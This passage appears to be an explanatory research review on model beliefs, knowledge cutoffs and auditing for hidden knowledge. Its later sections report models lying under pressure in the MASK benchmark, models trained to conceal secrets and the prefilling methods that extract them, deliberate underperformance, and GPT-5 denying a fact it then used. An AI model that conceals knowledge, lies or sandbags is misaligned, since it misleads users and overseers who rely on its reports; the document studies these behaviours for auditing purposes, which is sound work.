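where the log-odds of a probability *x* are ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The number β had to be positive, so a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated α and β for each kind of decision from one set of cases, then turned to cases they had held back. They inferred *z* for each of those from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the reports from the decisions.

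For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation. Accuracy broadly rose with general capability and was much lower for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible formula, made no noticeable difference.

For the strongest models, the formula also predicted choices on kinds of question that were not used to estimate it. The researchers could estimate it from two of the three presentations and predict choices in the third, or estimate it from two domains and predict choices in another. These results are harder to explain if the models have a separate habit for each kind of prompt.

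A single reported probability predicted a model's decisions nearly as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the answers' combined performance above chance. If all the answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, the reported probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a good way to predict its decisions, at least on cases like these.

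The experiment also showed how much a belief can change between conversations. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a report and a decision from separate conversations can disagree because the model reached a different conclusion in each. Yamin and colleagues compared reports and decisions from separate conversations, as did Pal and colleagues in their betting test.

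Even if a model's reported probabilities accurately predict its decisions, that doesn't show that it uses one stored number for both. A patient's age and diabetes could make the model more likely to answer "70%" and, separately, more likely to answer "screen". An interpretationist could still call this pattern a belief.

### Predictable decisions at the wrong threshold

A model can be perfectly predictable and still misapply the threshold in its instructions. Suppose it reports probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for four patients, and accepts a bet at 2 to 1 only for the last. Its choices are predictable because it always accepts above some point between 60% and 80%. But it should accept above 33.3%, so it was wrong to decline the bets at 40% and 60%.

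Smolin and Wilder's main analysis wouldn't penalise this model, because it estimates the threshold from the model's behaviour. They therefore compared the estimated thresholds with the ones the models were instructed to use. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models they tested, came closest to following its instructions. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B was further still.

The weaker models also showed *framing effects*, changes in a decision caused by how the choice is presented. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion might explain this difference. But it can't explain why a model misapplies an instruction to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of disease, because that prompt mentions no gains or losses.

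The model that reports 60% and refuses a bet at 2 to 1 may therefore have a stable belief and a threshold of around 70% for bets. Offering it the same odds on several events would test this. Its decisions still depend on its reports if it consistently accepts when it reports 80% and refuses when it reports 60%, but not if it accepts just as often at 40% as at 80%.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

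| Study | Some of the models tested | Could the model reason in writing before deciding? | What a decision has to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, betting test | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | The best bet for the reported probability |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | The exact threshold set by the penalty |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B | No | The best response to the estimated belief |
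| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | Depends on the model | Any consistent set of preferences |
| Smolin and Wilder, main analysis | GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | A threshold estimated from the model's own behaviour |

The last column accounts for a lot of the disagreement. The model with the four patients would pass Smolin and Wilder's main analysis and satisfy Yamin and colleagues' second condition, but it would get only half marks under a rule like Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' penalties also required thresholds of up to 99%, while Smolin and Wilder's thresholds went no higher than 33.3%.

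The size of the gap also depends on the model. Most of the evidence for a large gap comes from models older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder also found poor consistency in weaker models. Writing out the relevant numbers before deciding probably helps too. A model that has just written "about 60%, and the threshold is a third" only has to compare two numbers, whereas the models in the repeated game had to estimate the opponent's strategy and compare the payoffs before answering with a single letter.

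### What remains in dispute

It is unclear whether strong models would abstain when a wrong answer is heavily penalized. Nobody has yet compared the two tasks using the same models and thresholds. A tester could show a model an answer it gave earlier and offer a bet that gains one point if the answer is right and loses ten if it is wrong. If the model declines the bet but still answers when the same payoffs appear as exam marks, its problem is a habit of answering rather than a failure to use its confidence. DeepSeek V3.2 would be a useful model to start with because both studies tested it and only 18.1% of its decisions fitted the threshold at high penalties.

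The studies also disagree about which models are likely to be consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rises with capability. Pal and colleagues found that it correlated only moderately with performance on the task (0.51 on average) and weakly with how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy (0.17 on average). They concluded that acting on one's confidence is largely a separate ability. But they had at most seven models for each comparison, and a correlation across seven models must reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only one of their 16 correlations was that high, so their data can't settle whether the ability is separate.

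Matching the scoring rules wouldn't remove the gap in games, because even when the best response was easy to calculate, the models did worse than they would have by acting on their own stated estimates. The result for GPT-5.4 mini suggests that the gap is smaller in more capable models but still present. A tester could measure how much of the remaining gap comes from answering immediately by giving the same model the same three-action games with and without room to write before it moves, and scoring both sets of moves against the belief it reports.

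## Comparing a model's stated knowledge cutoff with the recency of what it uses

A language model's training data ends at some date, and the model can't know about later events unless someone supplies the information. People often ask a chatbot for this date, its knowledge cutoff, to decide whether to trust it about recent events. The date it gives is its *stated cutoff*. The developer may publish a different date, and both may differ from the *effective cutoff*, which is how recent the model's knowledge of a given subject or source is.

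*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. It gives the example of someone who asks a model with a published cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that the model's knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

### The dates that developers publish

A developer may publish two cutoff dates for the same model. In October 2025, Anthropic listed a training data cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A user who asked the model about an event in April 2025 might have got a good answer, a partial one or none.

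Testers should check the current documentation, because developers change what they publish. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a single date, June 2026, for all current Claude models and referred readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the two cutoffs. But the summary tables that Anthropic (2026) published there for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 included neither cutoff.

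A single cutoff date can also hide differences between parts of the training data. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the model's datasets have various cutoff dates, and the company collected some of the data as late as July 2026, the month it released the model. Data collected in July may contain little about July, since most web pages are older.

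Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its published cutoff. The release date is a firmer limit, although a developer can add newer information through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.

### Why a model may give the wrong date

Unless its prompt states its cutoff, a model has to produce the date the way it produces any other answer. One source of error is text about earlier models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, when asked, gave its cutoff as September 2021, nearly three years before the published date of July 2024. September 2021 was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date from web pages or chat transcripts about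 that model.

Finetuning can also teach a model to state a fixed cutoff, which may become wrong if later training adds newer facts. Finetuning also easily changes the year a model gives as the current one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) added 200 to every year in a small model's finetuning data, and the model then gave the current year as 2223. A system prompt can also make a model state the wrong cutoff if a developer copies the prompt from an older model without updating the date.

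Even a model that estimates its cutoff from its training data is likely to pick too early a date. People keep writing about events for years, so the training data contains much less text about the last few months before the cutoff than will eventually exist. The model may therefore place those months after its cutoff.

### Finding the version of a page that a model predicts best

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs from how well models predict text, without asking them anything. A model usually predicts text better if it has seen that text, or something very similar, in training.

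1. Collect monthly versions of the same pages. The researchers used about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Give the model the first 512 tokens of each version and measure its *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average. This is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

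If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time.

The method worked well on models whose training data was known. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on a collection that included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and they predicted versions from that month best. But RedPajama, whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, predicted versions from mid-2019 best.

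The researchers searched the training data to find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Even a new crawl contains many old copies, and one from 2023 can include versions from as early as 2016.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. One dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of its articles from other sites. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web then made up a larger share of its training data.

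The method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many commercial developers don't provide. It also finds the version of a source that a model has learned best, which may be much older than the latest facts the model knows.

### Looking for a drop in accuracy

Pęzik and colleagues used a method that works through an ordinary chat interface. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers they judged nobody could have predicted, or about seven for each week of news. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers prompted models to answer "I don't know" instead of speculating, and DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

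An algorithm called PELT then divided the scores, in date order, into periods with different averages. Each extra division carries a penalty, so the algorithm adds one only where the average changes sharply, and a sharp drop suggests a cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Published cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
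| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops may have been trained in separate stages. That is plausible for any one model, but models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023. The questions may have become harder around then, or the web data that many developers share may have changed. Grok-4 and GPT-4o show no drop then, so the later questions were at least answerable.

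Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions in its first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. Its score may have fallen partly because it was more cautious about recent events, even when it knew the answer. Finetuning can also change how often a model refuses. In Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted claims, synthetic document finetuning reduced the refusal rate on questions about events after the model's cutoff from 50% to 20%. A tester should therefore report wrong answers and refusals separately.

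The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on monthly US economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, about two years before its last drop on news questions. This may be because far fewer documents mention a particular month's exchange rate than a major news story.

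Qian and colleagues also compared what models knew with what they claimed to know. Each answer came in two versions, one saying that the model knew the value and the other that it was guessing. Llama kept claiming to know many of the values until early 2023, long after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 understated its knowledge. It claimed to know only 38% of the values, but when it said it didn't know, it still answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with about 27% by chance. That result excludes economic figures and share prices that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

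GPT-5's denials may be partly justified, because the questions were multiple choice and a model might recognise a share price in a list without being able to recall it. But someone who used those denials to estimate its cutoff would still greatly underestimate what it could use.

### Old knowledge or the wrong year

A model may give an outdated answer because it hasn't learned the new fact or because it assumes that today's date is earlier than it is. Several ordinary tasks can show which facts and which date it uses:

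- Someone's current age depends on the date the model assumes, since the date of birth doesn't change.
- The current holder of an office depends on both the assumed date and the model's knowledge of recent events.
- The version of a software library that a model chooses when writing code may show how recent its knowledge is. But older versions appear in more examples, so the tester should also ask directly for the newest version.
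- The year a model puts on a plan for "next summer" shows the date it assumes.

Suppose it is 1 December 2026 and a model says Joe Biden is president of the United States, although Donald Trump succeeded him in January 2025. The table shows how three models that make this mistake would answer further questions. "Old knowledge" means the training data ends in mid-2024, and "wrong date" means the model assumes it is December 2024.

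| Question | Old knowledge, right date | Recent knowledge, wrong date | Old knowledge, wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old would Nikola Tesla be if he were alive today? | 170 | 168 | 168 |
| Who won the 2024 US presidential election? | Doesn't know | Trump | Doesn't know |
| It is 1 December 2026. Who is the US president? | Biden, or says it can't know | Trump | Biden, or says it can't know |

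The first question tests only the date the model assumes, and the second tests only what it has learned. Putting the date in the prompt is enough to correct the model in the middle column, but the other two models need newer information, such as web search results. A model with old knowledge might still guess "Trump", so a tester should repeat the test with less predictable events.

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on a reform of 1 July 2025, when Vietnam merged many of its provinces and reduced the total from 63 to 34. Twenty of the models could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. But when a question about an old address included no date, 14 of these 20 answered with the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a month and year to the question raised this rate to as much as 100% for some models.

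The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. When models could reason and the question began with an "as of" date, 7 of 8 never gave the old province alone. These results come from single runs on 80 addresses. The addresses named districts that no longer exist, which might reasonably suggest that the user wanted an answer based on the old map.

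van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar gap between the year a model states and the year its grammar assumes. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs such as "was" with those of present and future verbs such as "is" and "will". The first year for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" is the year the model treats as current. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, this was about 10 months from the end of the training data on average.

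The researchers then finetuned a small model, OLMo 2 1B, to read the current year from its system prompt. Across 351 years, the model stated the right one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. When told that it was 2058, for example, it gave the year as 2058 but switched tenses at 2030. The best of the larger models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the year in the prompt, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time.

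Choosing a verb tense is a narrow use of the date. A model that uses outdated tenses might still calculate someone's age correctly from the year in its prompt, so a tester should check both.

### Asking a model to answer from an earlier date

Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore recent facts. To test how well a model forecasts, for example, they might ask it to predict events from 2019 as if it were still 2018. If the model uses what it has learned about 2019, the test measures memory instead of forecasting.

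Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models did this for about 82.5% of direct factual questions, 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, and only 19.2% of questions where an event after that date affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020. If it says 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic postponement, which the question doesn't mention.

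Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. But telling an ordinary model to reason step by step can make it do worse. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, June 2026), GPT-4o succeeded 50.5% of the time on a filtered set of the same questions with the plain instruction, and 25.1% when told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff.

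They proposed two short steps instead. In Self-Recall, the model first restates its cutoff in a sentence. In Question-Recall, it writes down relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. Using both raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66.4%.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Using both steps raised its average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the right answer was "no" every time, so a model that had become more likely to say "no" would also have improved. Including cutoffs after the event, when the right answer is "yes", would rule this out.

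A model may use knowledge of later events even when it claims not to have it. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict financial figures, then repeated the questions with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the month before the outcome. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When told it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" the exact price, $55.51.

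Someone testing GPT-5 as a forecaster could easily mistake that answer for skill. Qian and colleagues recommend testing a model only on periods after its measured cutoff for the subject. Using events from after the model's release is even safer, if the model can't search the web and its system prompt contains no newer information.

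## Finding facts that a model uses but does not state

Researchers could tell that GPT-5 was using a share price it denied knowing, because they already knew the price and which question to ask. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model may not know which fact to look for, and the model may deny the fact, leave it out or be unable to put it into words.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can test auditing methods on models to which they have given a secret. Cywiński and colleagues did this with three kinds of model. The first uses the user's gender but denies knowing it. The second gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The third receives an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but refuses to reveal it.

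The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked the second model to give hints about any word, to see whether it chose the secret one. Like the gender model, the other two did about as well as an ordinary model with the secret in its prompt.

A smaller language model then served as the auditor. It received one exchange, along with anything an auditing method had added, and had to name the secret. It was also given the type of secret, so with the gender model it only had to choose between male and female, and guessing would be right half the time.

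The best methods needed no access to the network's internals. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With these methods, the auditor found the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. The methods worked less well for the secret word, because finetuning had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

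Reading the hidden states also helped the auditor, though less than prefilling did. The researchers used the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features people can label. As a control, they took the same readings from the original models, which generally didn't help the auditor, so the useful signal came from the secret training.

A model can refuse to discuss a secret without retrieving it, so its hidden states may not contain the secret during the refusal. An auditor should therefore also examine the hidden states while the model does a task that depends on the secret.

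These secrets were fairly easy to find. Each came from a single round of finetuning, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might have uncovered them through ordinary conversation.

### Suppressed knowledge in released models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge that they had not planted in the models. Several Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects or answer falsely, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3 32B tended to answer badly, and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers.

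The three methods that worked best were putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, having the model continue a plain document instead of a chat, and finetuning it on general examples of honesty. The smaller of two Qwen3 models revealed 26% of the facts in ten ordinary answers to each question, and 73% after honesty finetuning. The finetuning examples did not cover the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the facts before the finetuning.

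The two prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the Qwen3 models write the user's message made their answers less honest, although this method had worked very well on the planted secrets. A method that succeeds on purpose-built models may therefore fail on others.

These results show that the models store the facts, but not that they use them elsewhere. The best evidence of use comes from another experiment. The researchers showed a model its own answer as if a different model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3's verdicts were nearly as good as an uncensored model's, so Qwen3 probably used the suppressed facts to make them. A stricter test would be a task that depends on a censored fact without asking about it, such as working out someone's age at the time of a censored event.

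### Removed facts that still support other answers

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model, perhaps because someone has asked them to delete personal information. *Unlearning* is further training meant to do this. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that no longer states who runs the car company Tesla but can still state where Tesla's chief executive was born.

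They removed facts from two models, then tested the models on multi-hop questions that depended on those facts. The table gives results for one unlearning method, combined with training on facts to keep, and shows how often the models ranked the right answer first.

| Model | Removed facts, asked directly | Multi-hop questions that depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 99.2% | 98.1% |
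| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, before | 89.1% | 81.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, after | 36.6% | 88.5% |

The models' written answers show much less contrast. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, Phi's score fell by about half on both kinds of question, from 80.4 to 39.3 on one and from 52.6 to 26.9 on the other. Its score also fell on multi-hop questions about facts it was supposed to keep, so some of the loss was general damage.

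*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models. It measured forgetting as the share of a model's original accuracy that was lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. In its results, multi-hop questions, which require an ordinary chain of facts, showed less forgetting than direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, and more in the other 8. Multi-hop questions therefore don't always expose a fact that direct questions miss.

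Other forms of question sometimes exposed much more remaining knowledge. With one method, Llama's forgetting was 71.9% on direct questions but only 31.4% on questions that require eliminating the alternatives. But if such a question lists the alternatives, the model may find the answer by logic alone.

The stronger evidence that facts remained came from quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantizing Llama after two of the methods restored more than 80% of the answers it seemed to have forgotten. Rounding the weights adds no information about the world, so the model must still have stored those facts.

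A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't prove that the removed fact survived. The model may have taken a shortcut, or it may have inferred the fact again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that related facts left in the model can make this inference possible. For example, a model that no longer states who runs a company might still store the name of the person who signs its annual letter to shareholders. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore describes deep unlearning as making a fact impossible to infer from what the model retains.

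A missing answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, notes that a model can refuse to answer even when its knowledge is intact.

### Facts that no training document states

A model can also learn a fact that its training data does not state. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". The distances implied that City 50337 was Paris, but no finetuning document stated this, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away.

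The researchers did this for five hidden cities and then asked the model about them without letting it reason in writing. The model named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a common local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. It could therefore both state and use what it had inferred. The two figures don't show that it did both equally well, because choosing from a list is easier than naming a city.

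Results were weaker for more complex hidden facts. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions could often define the simple ones, but they were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function to the result of another. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) later trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. GPT-4o could then identify at least one of the chatbots from example replies, although it had not been trained on any of that chatbot's replies.

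An auditor who searches the training data for a fact, finds nothing and concludes that the model doesn't have it may therefore be wrong.

### Asking a model what it has learned

Hidden facts would be much easier to find if models could describe what they learned in training. Most research on this concerns habits of behaviour, not facts. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that Qwen3 models of three sizes reported habits acquired in finetuning less than 10% of the time. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of models with known habits. With the adapter, the smallest model reported its habits correctly 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%.

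The adapter also helped an auditing agent identify habits that 56 models were trained to hide. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. But the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform, and falsely reported it in 15.8% of responses from models that didn't.

Even a correct report can include invented details. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models often described a habit correctly but made up its trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish. Auditors should therefore treat these reports as hypotheses to test.

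A model may also describe itself correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). A useful control is to ask the same questions of a model that lacks the hidden fact.

A model that fails to report a fact when asked one way may report it when asked another way. The finetuned models in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* could hardly ever list the ingredients they avoided. But when asked what they would use in a particular dish, their answers correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each forbidden ingredient would appear in the recipe. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time.

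### Statements under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models contradict their own beliefs when they have a reason to. For each of about 1,500 claims, they followed these steps:

1. Put the model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide.
2. Ask about the claim neutrally three times in separate prompts. For yes-or-no claims, ask two related questions as well.
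3. Have another language model identify which version of the claim each answer supports.
4. Count a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other but the statement under pressure contradicts them.

Evasive answers and cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent don't count as lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of situation, which include inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and standing by an earlier false statement.

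Among models available in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

Some of that tendency may come from the scoring. Suppose two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs. If the smaller one has consistent beliefs about 50% of the claims and the larger one about 90%, their scores will be 25% and 45%. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. A fairer comparison would leave out claims on which a model has no consistent belief, as the researchers did in some other analyses.

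### When the neutral answer also differs from use

MASK treats a model's neutral answer as its belief. Ren and colleagues say a belief should also guide a model in related situations, such as giving directions to a country's capital, but they check for beliefs only by asking more questions. The model that hides the user's gender would deny knowing it both under pressure and when asked neutrally, so comparing the two answers would not reveal that it knows.

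A tester can add a third measurement by giving the model a task that depends on the fact. Suppose a model selling cakes for a bakery tells a customer that the marzipan cake contains no almonds. The tester also asks the model a neutral question about the cake and has it plan a menu for a guest with an almond allergy.

| To the customer | Asked neutrally | In the menu | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
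| No almonds | Almonds | Leaves the cake out | The model contradicted a fact that it both states and uses |
| No almonds | Almonds | Includes the cake | The neutral answer may not be what the model relies on |
| No almonds | No almonds | Leaves the cake out | The model may be using a fact that it denies |
| No almonds | No almonds | Includes the cake | The model is consistently mistaken |

MASK would count a lie in the first two rows and none in the third. But the second row is weak evidence of a lie, because the model may have failed to recall or apply the fact, and the third row needs more investigation. A single menu is not enough evidence to settle any of the three cases.

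### Four explanations for a fact used but not stated

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Concealment: the model withholds the fact because of what would happen if it disclosed it | It states the fact when disclosure is harmless and denies it when disclosure would interfere with its goal |
| Trained refusal: certain questions produce a denial whatever the consequences | Changing the consequences makes no difference, but prefilling or a different format brings out the fact |
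| Inability to report: the fact guides behaviour, but the model can't put it into words | Prefilling and multiple-choice questions don't bring out the fact, but changing the fact still changes the behaviour |
| Shortcut: the behaviour fits the fact but depends on something else | Changing the fact makes no difference, but changing some other cue does |

Prefilling can't distinguish concealment from trained refusal, because it may get around either. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the consequences of disclosure while keeping the question the same. Trained refusal seems more likely for the censored models. Casademunt and colleagues found that adding even unrelated conversations to the prompt made the models' answers more honest, though these conversations gave them no new reason to disclose anything.

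A shortcut explains the recipe models' behavior at least as well as an inability to report the facts they use. After finetuning on example recipes, the models also became less likely to name the forbidden ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. They named at least one for 36% of dishes, compared with 93% before. A model that used the fact "I avoid butter" would still say that chefs use it. The study concludes that these models had learned to suppress certain words in any context.

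The model that hides the user's gender might have learned a similar habit, such as always giving advice suited to women. A tester could check by asking for advice for the user's brother. If the model used a fact about the user, its advice should change for the brother and change back when the user next asks for advice for themselves.

### What a lie requires beyond a mismatch

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that someone else believe it. A mismatch between the facts a model states and the facts it uses does not meet this definition in several ways.

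MASK counts a response as a lie only if the model asserts something false, so it doesn't count omissions, such as quoting prices in pounds without mentioning the user's country.

"I have no information about your gender" is a claim about the model itself, so it is a lie only if the model also believes that it has this information. The model's use of the user's gender doesn't establish that belief. The men who preferred the photograph with enlarged pupils could have sincerely denied noticing any difference in the eyes. An auditor would need evidence that the model represents its own knowledge, such as correct predictions of how its advice would change if the user's gender were different.

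Intent is the hardest part to establish. Ren and colleagues build intent into the situations instead of testing for it. In a follow-up, they asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether what it had said was true, and its answers agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that it could recognise its false statements, but it doesn't establish intent to deceive, because an actor could also identify which of their lines were false.

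A better test of intent is to change whether the falsehood could work. In the bakery example, the customer might mention having read the ingredients on the label. If the model denies the almonds only to customers who haven't seen the label, and acknowledges the almonds when the sale doesn't depend on the answer, it is probably trying to mislead. If it denies them to everyone, it may only be repeating what it was instructed or trained to say.
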